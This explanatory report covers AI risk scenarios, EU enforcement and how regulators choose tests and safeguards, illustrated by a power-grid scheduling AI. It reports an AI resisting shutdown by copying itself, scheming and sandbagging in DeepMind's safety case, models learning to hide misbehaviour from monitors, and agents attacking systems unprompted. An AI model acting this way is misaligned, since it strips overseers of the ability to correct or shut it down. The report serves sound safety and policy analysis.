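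Suppose the criminal gang that got in through a forgotten connection also wants to keep the scheduler running until the ransom arrives. The gang has to take over the scheduler, rewrite it so that it ignores shutdown orders without crashing, and hide the change from the engineers. Its chance of a takeover within a year was about 0.56. If it manages the rewriting one time in 50 and hides the change half the time, its overall chance is

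0.56 × 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

An AI model that made the takeover certain would raise the overall chance only to 0.01, while one that raised the chance of a successful rewrite to 0.4 would raise it to 0.11. Help with a step that succeeds with probability p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, so help with the hardest step can increase it the most. The regulator should therefore care more about whether a model can rewrite control software than whether it can find open connections.

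The threshold comes from the same sum. If the regulator will accept an overall chance of 3% a year, the chance of a successful rewrite must satisfy

p ≤ 0.03 ÷ (0.56 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Testers could give a model to people as skilled as the gang, let them attack a copy of the scheduler, and issue a warning if more than about one in nine attacks succeeds.

The analyst should test the step where AI could make the most difference, which is not always the hardest one. If the gang's main difficulty were bribing an engineer, a better model might hardly help. The step to test can also shift as models improve. Once a model makes rewriting easy, hiding the change may become the main obstacle, and the regulator would then need a new test.

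Other scenarios for the grid lead to quite different tests:

| Scenario | Deciding step | What the step needs | Test | Unacceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang makes the scheduler ignore shutdown orders | Rewriting the control software | Ability | People with the gang's skills attack a copy, with and without the model | More than one success in nine |
| The scheduler avoids a shutdown to prevent power cuts | Starting a copy of itself elsewhere | Tendency, and access to other machines | Repeated shutdowns in a simulation where copying is possible | Any attempt |
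| A faulty update overloads the lines | Underestimating demand in cold weather | Unreliability | Thousands of simulated cold days | Any dangerous schedule |
| The ministry disables the regulator's switch | Supplying a console that only records orders | A willing contractor | An unannounced shutdown drill | The scheduler is still running after fifteen minutes |

No evaluation of the AI model would reveal the ministry's scheme, because the scheme requires nothing unusual from the model. A company or regulator that starts from its existing tests rather than from scenarios could easily miss this.

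### The scenario provisions of the European code

Companies that sign the European Commission's code for the most advanced models commit themselves to most of this chain. They must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines the last as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is almost exactly a breach of the grid's principle. For each risk, the main steps are:

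- Under Measure 2.2, the company writes "appropriate" scenarios of how the risk could materialise. It decides how many to write and in how much detail.
- Under Measure 3.2, it evaluates what the model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow. The tests must include some open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour.
- Under Measure 3.3, it builds a risk model on the scenarios and takes the test results into account.
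- Under Measure 4.1, it defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the model improves later.

Appendix 3.2 requires a company's testers to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the misuse actors in the scenario could. Testers call this work "elicitation". It can involve good prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training, which often make a model perform much better. If the scenario features a team like the ten professionals in the code's security rules, having a junior employee type a few questions into a chat window is not an adequate test. The code covers testers' qualifications separately, suggesting for example a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and considers at least 20 working days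 appropriate for most tests.

The same appendix helps with accidents, because it also requires tests to match how people are expected to use the model. If a developer knows that a grid company plans to connect the model to power stations, testing it only in conversation would not be enough. However, the code covers general-purpose models, not the systems that other companies build from them, so it would not apply to the scheduler as a whole.

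A company can satisfy much of this with little thought about scenarios. The code ties scenarios closely to the risk model but only loosely to the choice of tests, which must suit "the model and the systemic risk". For the four compulsory risks, the company must define its tiers by the model's capabilities and may also include the model's tendencies. The code counts unreliability as a tendency, so a company could set tiers for loss of control that leave out how often a model makes mistakes. Such tiers suit the gang's scenario much better than the faulty update.

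Scenarios also affect how much outside testing a model gets. Under Appendix 2.2, a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it meets three conditions:

- the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk in question;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

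The company may then skip the independent outside evaluation that it would normally need for that risk. This avoids wasting a month on repeat tests of a slightly cheaper version of the same model. But the first condition favors a company that foresees fewer scenarios, because it will find fewer differences between them. Suppose a new version of the scheduler has the same test scores but can control household batteries directly, without going through the control room. A careless analyst would treat it as the same model and miss the new way to lose control.

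### Enforcement in late 2026

Providers of the most advanced models must meet the AI Act's requirements whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements on 2 August 2026, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding with companies for a year.

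The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, although lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

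In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which include how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The last question is the most useful for testing. Under the code, a serious incident or near miss can be grounds for a company to reassess its whole framework, and a company that has learned from one should be able to name the scenario it added and the test for it.

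Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, with supporters including Stuart Russell. The groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself, and the AI Office to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that the AI Office described its enforcement work to the forum on 16 November, but gives no details.

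The AI Office chairs a taskforce to help the companies that signed the code apply it consistently. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about models in real use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information would be particularly helpful for accidental scenarios, because ordinary use produces mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

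### Testing whether AI helps a novice

In one of the most discussed scenarios of deliberate harm, somebody with no laboratory training uses an AI model to acquire dangerous biological skills. Leading models already outperform experts on written biology tests, but those tests cannot show whether good advice is enough to get a novice through hands-on laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.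 The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of a sequence of three of the tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and more of them completed the step than in the other group for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

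Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is more informative than comparing four people with five.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the sequence, and built the trial to detect a gap of that size. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so "no significant difference" is compatible with uplift that a government would worry about. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic about the novices, predicting that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Anyone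 who sets a threshold by asking experts how a test score translates into real success should expect similar errors.

The participants' experience suggests why good written answers did not help them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped. On the one task where researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better. Novices may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next.

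An expert could do both, so the result is weak evidence about a scenario in which a trained scientist uses AI. The trial also tested only some steps of an attack, leaving out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous project.

The models are now well over a year old, and their successors are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Later models might give fewer wrong answers or make better use of photographs of a participant's work. The AI group was already getting further through the tasks, so modest improvements might allow more participants to complete them. Only another trial could establish this. A trial lasting months is too slow to repeat for every release, so companies will probably have to use quicker tests to decide when to run another.

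### Testing how often a system fails

An attacker who can try again needs a model that succeeds once. The grid company needs one that does not fail, and an average score hides the difference. Suppose that a model answers the same question correctly in five tries out of six. Someone who picks one of the six answers at random has an 83% chance of a correct one. Someone who picks four is certain to have at least one correct answer, but the chance that all four are correct is

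C(5,4) ÷ C(6,4) = 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 33%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An attacker who can check each answer cares about the 100%, and an operator who must act on every answer cares about the 33%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to measure reliability on easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam, published by Google researchers in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of one problem that differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, without tools.

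The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Each also got at least one correct answer in 16 tries on every family, with four tries per version. But the chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 86%, and for the weakest of the 18 models it was 19%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

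The 86% is actually higher than it would be if errors struck at random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent of the others, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain questions, which a model gets wrong repeatedly. Grid engineers can find and fix an error that recurs under the same conditions more easily than one that comes and goes. But if those conditions are rare, such as a very cold night, the scheduler could perform very well on average and still fail whenever they occur. Running it again as a check would probably produce the same mistake.

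Small error rates also add up. If the scheduler issues a new schedule every five minutes and each is safe with probability 0.999, the chance of a whole day without a dangerous one is

0.999²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.75

if the errors are independent. The grid would face at least one dangerous schedule every four days or so. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a single failure, and if cold weather is the danger, all 3,000 should simulate cold weather.

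Humanity's First Exam is a limited guide to accidents. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their earlier test models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. The questions are also short, and wrong answers harm nobody. People did less well than the exam's name suggests, as four people who each tried the original question from every family got 91% of their answers right, below the best models' average for single tries on the full set. The researchers did not measure whether one person would get all 16 right. For the grid, the company would have to test both the scheduler and the engineers who would catch its errors, since the relevant comparison is between those two.

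### A safety case that tested the wrong abilities

A scenario can also lead to a careful test of something that the harm does not require. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one addressed scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of at least one.

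If the first part is true, this is an efficient way to choose tests, because a model that fails either test can't cause the harm. If it is false, the model may still be dangerous even if the tests are perfect.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for paths to severe harm that don't require the supposedly necessary abilities. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this and other checks. They developed their own risk pathways instead of starting from DeepMind's. METR, an evaluation group, has similarly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside.

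The reviewers found several plausible scenarios. Staff could come to rely on AI so much that the company's safety checks weaken, leaving fewer obstacles for a later model. Something similar happened at the grid company, without any stealth. A model might also cause severe harm by being unreliable in an important job. The reviewers pointed to two accidents that didn't involve AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change reached a powerful system and the usual controls did not stop it.

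The accidents also weaken DeepMind's safety case about scheming. If one bad update can get through ordinary controls by chance, a scheming model might need to deceive its overseers only once to do damage, which is less demanding than matching the stealth of a top human expert. This does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done it, since the reviewers did not test the model. DeepMind could fairly reply that plain mistakes belong outside a safety case about scheming, though the reviewers say they could not tell whether mistakes were in scope.

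Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence from DeepMind's own tests separately. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. This was partly because nothing ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could. They also credited DeepMind with setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, without which outsiders could not have found the gap. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's deployment or had written it purely as research.

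### Company frameworks

Because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the code, their safety frameworks should have a common core. Each company must define the tiers, say which safeguards apply at each one, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices align with the code. But each company writes its own scenarios, so two frameworks with similar tiers could be based on quite different accounts of what goes wrong.

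DeepMind's framework, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. A lower alert threshold gives warning that a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next scheduled tests will stay below the critical level too. This assumption saves effort when progress is steady, but it could fail if a new model improves suddenly. DeepMind is also working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking.

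The reviewers' main complaint about the framework is that its three areas do not cover everything. Mistakes and structural risks fall outside them, although DeepMind discusses both in other work. Combinations of risks, such as misuse and misalignment together, also fall outside them. Suppose the gang orders the grid's scheduler to stay on until the ransom arrives, and the scheduler already tends to avoid shutdowns because they cut off households. A test for misuse might show that the gang cannot rewrite the software, and a test for misalignment might show that the scheduler shuts down when an engineer insists. Neither would show what the scheduler does when the gang tells it to ignore the engineer, unless somebody wrote down that scenario and tested it.

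## How do scenarios decide which safeguards come first?

The grid's regulator cannot afford every safeguard that its scenarios suggest, so it has to identify which scenarios each safeguard would interrupt and then work out which safeguards would prevent the most harm. The first step depends heavily on whether the harm is deliberate or accidental, because a safeguard against one can be useless against the other, as a background check is against a faulty update or a cold-weather test is against a bribed engineer.

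### Matching remedies to routes

Google DeepMind sorts the dangers of AI with the remedies in mind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group together dangers that call for similar remedies, and the grouping depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent:

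| Area | What happens | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | Secure the model's weights, restrict access, monitor use, train the model to refuse |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Oversee training better, and treat the model as an untrusted insider |
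| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | An AI running a power grid overloads a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance | Test, deploy in stages, check actions before they take effect, avoid extreme stakes |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Automated companies compete until nobody can shut them down (the "production web") | New norms and institutions, usually different for each risk |

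The example in the last row comes from Critch and Russell. CSET's six mechanisms also separate intentional from unintentional harm, but they describe how past harms happened rather than what to do about them.

Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias a model picked up in training, so Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project would probably count as misalignment. That classification is enough reason for a developer to retrain the model and limit what it can access.

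Shah and colleagues' plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on people's, and they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because a single developer can do little about them.

DeepMind's reason for setting mistakes aside depends on its definition of severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity. It acknowledges that this very high bar partly explains why human mistakes so rarely cause severe harm. A national blackout might not meet the bar, so the regulator should not copy DeepMind's priorities. The argument also assumes that operators keep up their safety engineering, but the grid company let it lapse to save money. And ten copies of one model could make the same error on the same night, which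 engineers at ten power stations are unlikely to do.

The severity of a harm also affects when a safeguard has to be ready. For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and tightening the rules afterwards. They reject this approach for harms so severe that even one incident could be too many, but accept that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. The regulator could reasonably let the scheduler run one small region for a winter to find its forecasting errors, but it should not wait for a national blackout to find out whether engineers can take over.

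Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the laboratory, in which case they would combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment. The ministry's scheme is harder to classify. It was not misuse, because the contractor built the useless console on purpose. The scheduler was neither misaligned nor mistaken, and two organisations were plainly at fault. Restricting access to the model would not have helped, because the ministry was the paying customer.

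Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, matches measures to intent more directly:

| Intent | Measures |
|---|---|
| Intentional | Check who the customers are; detect and disrupt malicious use; strengthen the security of models; strengthen cybersecurity; build safety cases for the safeguards against misuse; govern AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses |
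| Unintentional | Improve accountability; analyse the causes of incidents |

A regulator who used only this table would have six measures against the gang and two against the grid company's neglect, and those two mostly help after something has gone wrong. But intent is only one of Chin's seven dimensions, and Chin lists further measures against accidents under the other six. Chin recommends STPA, the control-based method that suited the company's decline, for harms from feedback and cascading failures. For harms between several AI agents, the measures include mapping how the agents interact.

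Labels like these can also mislead. Chin classes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. That label fits a released virus poorly, because the virus could spread to outsiders, and anyone who relied on it would skip the measures Chin lists for harm to outsiders. Chin uses the dimensions to find broad measures, and step-by-step pathways to find measures for a particular scenario. The pathways seem the better guide for the grid, because they show which step a safeguard would interrupt.

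### A safeguard for both routes

Some safeguards do not need matching to an intent. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, show why with a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

The signs show only that the terms interact, and the formula isn't meant for calculation. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. On the grid, reliability testing reduces the hazard from faulty updates, and staff vetting reduces the hazard from corrupt employees. Engineers who can run the grid by hand improve the country's ability to cope, whichever hazard disables the scheduler.

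Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that people may have no ability to cope once they have lost control of a very powerful AI system. A manual fallback is useful mainly against a scheduler that engineers can still disconnect.

### Ranking three safeguards

Suppose the regulator can afford one of three safeguards this year. The accidental route, a faulty update that nobody corrects, has a 4% chance of happening each year and does 100 units of harm. On the deliberate route, a gang bribes an employee to sabotage the scheduler. This has a 1% chance each year and does 500 units of harm, because the gang chooses the coldest week. All these numbers are invented. The expected loss is

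0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 500 = 4 + 5 = 9 units a year

Shutdown drills, in which engineers practise running the grid by hand, come first because they reduce expected loss the most. They halve it on both the deliberate and accidental routes, a total reduction of 4.5. Staff vetting cuts expected loss on the deliberate route by 80%, a reduction of 4.0, and reliability testing cuts it on the accidental route by 80%, a reduction of 3.2.

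But the 1% is the number that the regulator knows least about. If the true figure is 0.2%, the expected loss from the deliberate route falls from 5 to 1. The 80% is doubtful too, because a gang that can no longer bribe an employee may break in through a forgotten remote connection instead, just as the ministry could switch paths when the regulator bought a better console. Suppose that vetting then cuts the deliberate route by only 30%:

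| Safeguard | Saving, deliberate route at 1% | Saving, deliberate route at 0.2% | Saving at 1%, if the gang adapts to vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown drills | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Staff vetting | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Reliability testing | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Testing moves from last place to first in the middle column, although nothing about testing or the accidental route has changed. If q is the yearly probability of the deliberate route and vetting works as planned, the savings are 2 + 250q for drills, 400q for vetting and 3.2 for testing. Testing is best when q is below 0.48%, drills are best between 0.48% and about 1.33%, and vetting is best above that. Drills are never last, because q would have to be both below 0.48%, where testing saves more than drills, and above about 1.33%, where vetting does.

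The regulator therefore only needs to judge which of three ranges q falls in. Even that may be too difficult, since an honest expert could easily give a range from 0.2% to 2%. In that case the drills are a sensible choice, because they rank first or second whichever range is correct.

This conclusion depends on the drills working as well as the regulator assumes. If they cut the loss on each route by a third instead of a half, they would save only 3.0 in the first column and rank last. The final column also favors the drills, because it assumes that the gang adapts to vetting but not to drills. A gang that learned to wreck the manual control desks might reduce the drills' effect on the deliberate route to 20%. The drills would then save 3.0, less than testing but still much more than vetting.

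Shah and colleagues suggest getting more realistic figures for safeguards against misuse by having a red team attack them. The red team would be given advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because real attackers may put in much more effort than the testers. Testing only whether employees can be bribed would support the 80% figure for vetting, while letting the red team try anything would give a figure closer to the 30%.

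The ranking changes again if the regulator can afford two safeguards. Assume that each removes the same share of whatever loss the other has left:

| Pair | Saving, deliberate route at 1% | Saving, deliberate route at 0.2% | Saving at 1%, if the gang adapts to vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills and vetting | 6.5 | 2.9 | 5.25 |
| Drills and testing | 6.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Vetting and testing | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

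In the first column, drills are the best single safeguard, but vetting and testing are the best pair. Drills prevent some of the same losses as vetting and testing, which do not overlap with each other. A regulator that bought safeguards in the order of the earlier table would choose drills and vetting, and prevent less harm than with vetting and testing.

Cost can change the order too. If drills cost 1.8 units a year and testing costs 0.3, the net savings in the first column are 2.7 for drills and 2.9 for testing, so testing narrowly comes first. Drills are likely to be expensive, because people schedule power stations less efficiently than the software does and may cause small power cuts while they practise.

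However, the regulator must also uphold a principle, and none of these savings measures how well a safeguard does that. Of the three safeguards, only the drills restore people's ability to shut the scheduler down. Unannounced drills would also reveal that the ministry's console is useless.

The regulator was also considering a switch that the ministry cannot disable. If only two engineers can balance the grid, the main effect of using such a switch would be a blackout. The switch becomes valuable once a fallback exists, so the drills should come first unless the regulator already knows that the engineers can cope.

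### When safeguards conflict

The safeguards discussed so far overlap at worst, but some safeguards against one danger increase another. Shah and colleagues propose reducing mistakes partly by making AI more capable, while much of their work on misuse aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. A scheduler that has a better model of the grid will overload fewer lines, but it will also be more useful to a gang that takes it over.

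One of the main reasons for confidence in today's models, their limited abilities, also won't apply to more capable ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A ranking of safeguards that relies on limited abilities needs to be redone for each new model.

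Training and monitoring can also conflict. Shah and colleagues caution that if a monitor catches a model misbehaving, training the model until the alarms stop could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The developer would lose the monitor as a source of evidence and might not notice, because the alarms would decrease whether the model had improved or had learned to hide.

On the grid, many safeguards conflict over speed. Operators should fix a security weakness quickly, before an attacker exploits it, but they need to test the update slowly in case it is faulty, as CrowdStrike's was. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend separating duties so that no one can control or misuse a system alone. If a shutdown needs two signatures, one bribed engineer cannot black out the country, but the control room may miss its fifteen-minute limit if the second signatory is asleep. The regulator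 could require two people to restart the scheduler or change its objectives, but let one person stop it once a fallback is in place.

### Openness and the cryptography dispute

Openness is harder to deal with, because the same report can prevent an accident and help an attacker. Suppose the grid company nearly loses the main lines one night and publishes a full account. Other grid companies would learn to check their cold-weather forecasts and keep up their engineers' skills, but a gang would also learn that only two people can run the grid by hand, and perhaps which nights they have off.

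A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 involved the same conflict on a much larger scale. AI companies had been using their models to look for weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps online data private, and at first they published their findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. In late November the company published further results on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption.

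The companies handled other discoveries differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

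Accounts differ on whether the government also wanted the research to stop. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Officials feared that China could steal the results. Maura Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. The joint statement announced no pause and defended continued testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

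In the 2026 article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supported caution about disclosing discoveries but opposed slowing the research that produces them. Cryptography has become strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can count on keeping a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited the article, have an interest in continuing their own research, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

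The disagreement about a pause is partly about two probabilities. Suppose that, if the companies stop looking, there is a 20% chance that a hostile state finds a certain weakness before everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems. If a company finds it first and warns people, they replace those systems sooner and the chance falls to 8%. But the hostile state may also steal the discovery, with probability t. The research reduces the danger if

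0.08 + 0.92t < 0.20, so t < 0.13

With these invented figures, the research is worthwhile if the chance of theft, t, is below about 13%. Officials who fear Chinese theft worry about t, while Goldwasser argues that the 20% is high. Better security at the laboratories strengthens the case for research. A pause would not protect discoveries the companies have already made, so restricting access to those makes sense on either view.

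Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which VandeHei compared to "a secret regulatory regime". This may well be stopping dangerous releases, but other developers cannot learn from decisions they never hear about, and outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA is looking for the right things.

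An agency can sometimes publish a remedy without the details an attacker would need. The NSA has urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately, which they can do without knowing how the attacks work. This was possible because replacement standards already existed. The grid's regulator has a similar option. It can order every grid company to count the engineers who can run its network by hand, and to train more if there are fewer than six, without revealing that one company has only two.

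## How far can invented scenarios be trusted?

If the regulator makes every grid company train more engineers, it will be acting on an invented scenario. Some invented scenarios are now old enough to compare with what happened, and psychologists have studied how such scenarios affect people's judgement.

### What became of the 2018 scenarios

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 ways people might use AI to do harm within about five years, and illustrated them with four short stories. The work began at a workshop in Oxford in 2017. The group did not intend the scenarios as definitive forecasts and gave them no probabilities. Readers can therefore check which scenarios happened, but not whether the group overestimated or underestimated their likelihood.

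Fabricated video came about much as they described. They imagined realistic footage of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, and deepfake video has since become one of the most common types of entry in the AI Incident Database, as Booth reported for TIME. But much of the harm falls on private people rather than state leaders, through fraud and fake nude images.

Automated extortion has also occurred. The 2018 list included criminals using AI to pick victims by their likely willingness to pay, and to talk to ransom victims. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used the company's model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

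In one of the four stories, a man called Avinash posts angry messages about his government and buys smoke bombs for a protest. Prediction software flags him, and a police officer comes to his workplace. In the nearest case from 2025, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a user with suspected links to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for software that would warn police about Uyghurs' travel. A proposal is not a working system, so this is at best a partial match.

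In another story, an assassin buys a cleaning robot of the same make as those used by a ministry, hides a bomb inside, and lets it follow the other robots into the building. It cleans corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then detonates the bomb. No such attack has come to light. Ukraine did something similar in June 2025 when, according to its security service, it hid 117 drones in lorries and flew them at Russian air bases. But Ukraine was a state at war, and human pilots did most of the flying.

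### Software flaws

The easiest story to check with numbers is about ransomware called WannaLaugh. In it, AI becomes good at finding software flaws, which at first helps large companies and governments protect themselves. After a year or two, organised criminals adopt the same methods. They infect hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to get their data back.

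The first half has happened. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count was at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

The second half has not happened on anything like that scale. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed steady. But because the total has doubled, about twice as many flaws are under attack, 1,363 so far in 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a similar finding from Google that exploitation rose by almost 100%. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

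WannaLaugh spreads through dozens of new flaws that the criminals' own AI has found. But according to Google's analysts, cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record, attackers mostly seem to use AI to study flaws that are already public and to turn the most serious ones into weapons within days. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping the people who look for flaws more than the people who exploit them.

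Of the events in the story, the accident has the closest real parallel. To stop WannaLaugh, defenders send out countermeasures that wreck millions more devices and cause heating and lighting failures. In 2024, CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled millions of computers, though no criminal attack had provoked it.

Brundage and colleagues left out accidents and harm caused by competition between actors who mean no harm, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". They considered only cases in which a person or an organisation uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine somebody's security. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July 2026 therefore falls outside the collection, because nobody had told the model to attack anyone. The scenario in which engineers forget how to run a grid falls outside it too. The record of the 2018 scenarios is therefore some evidence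 of how far to trust invented scenarios about deliberate harm, but almost none for those about accidental harm.

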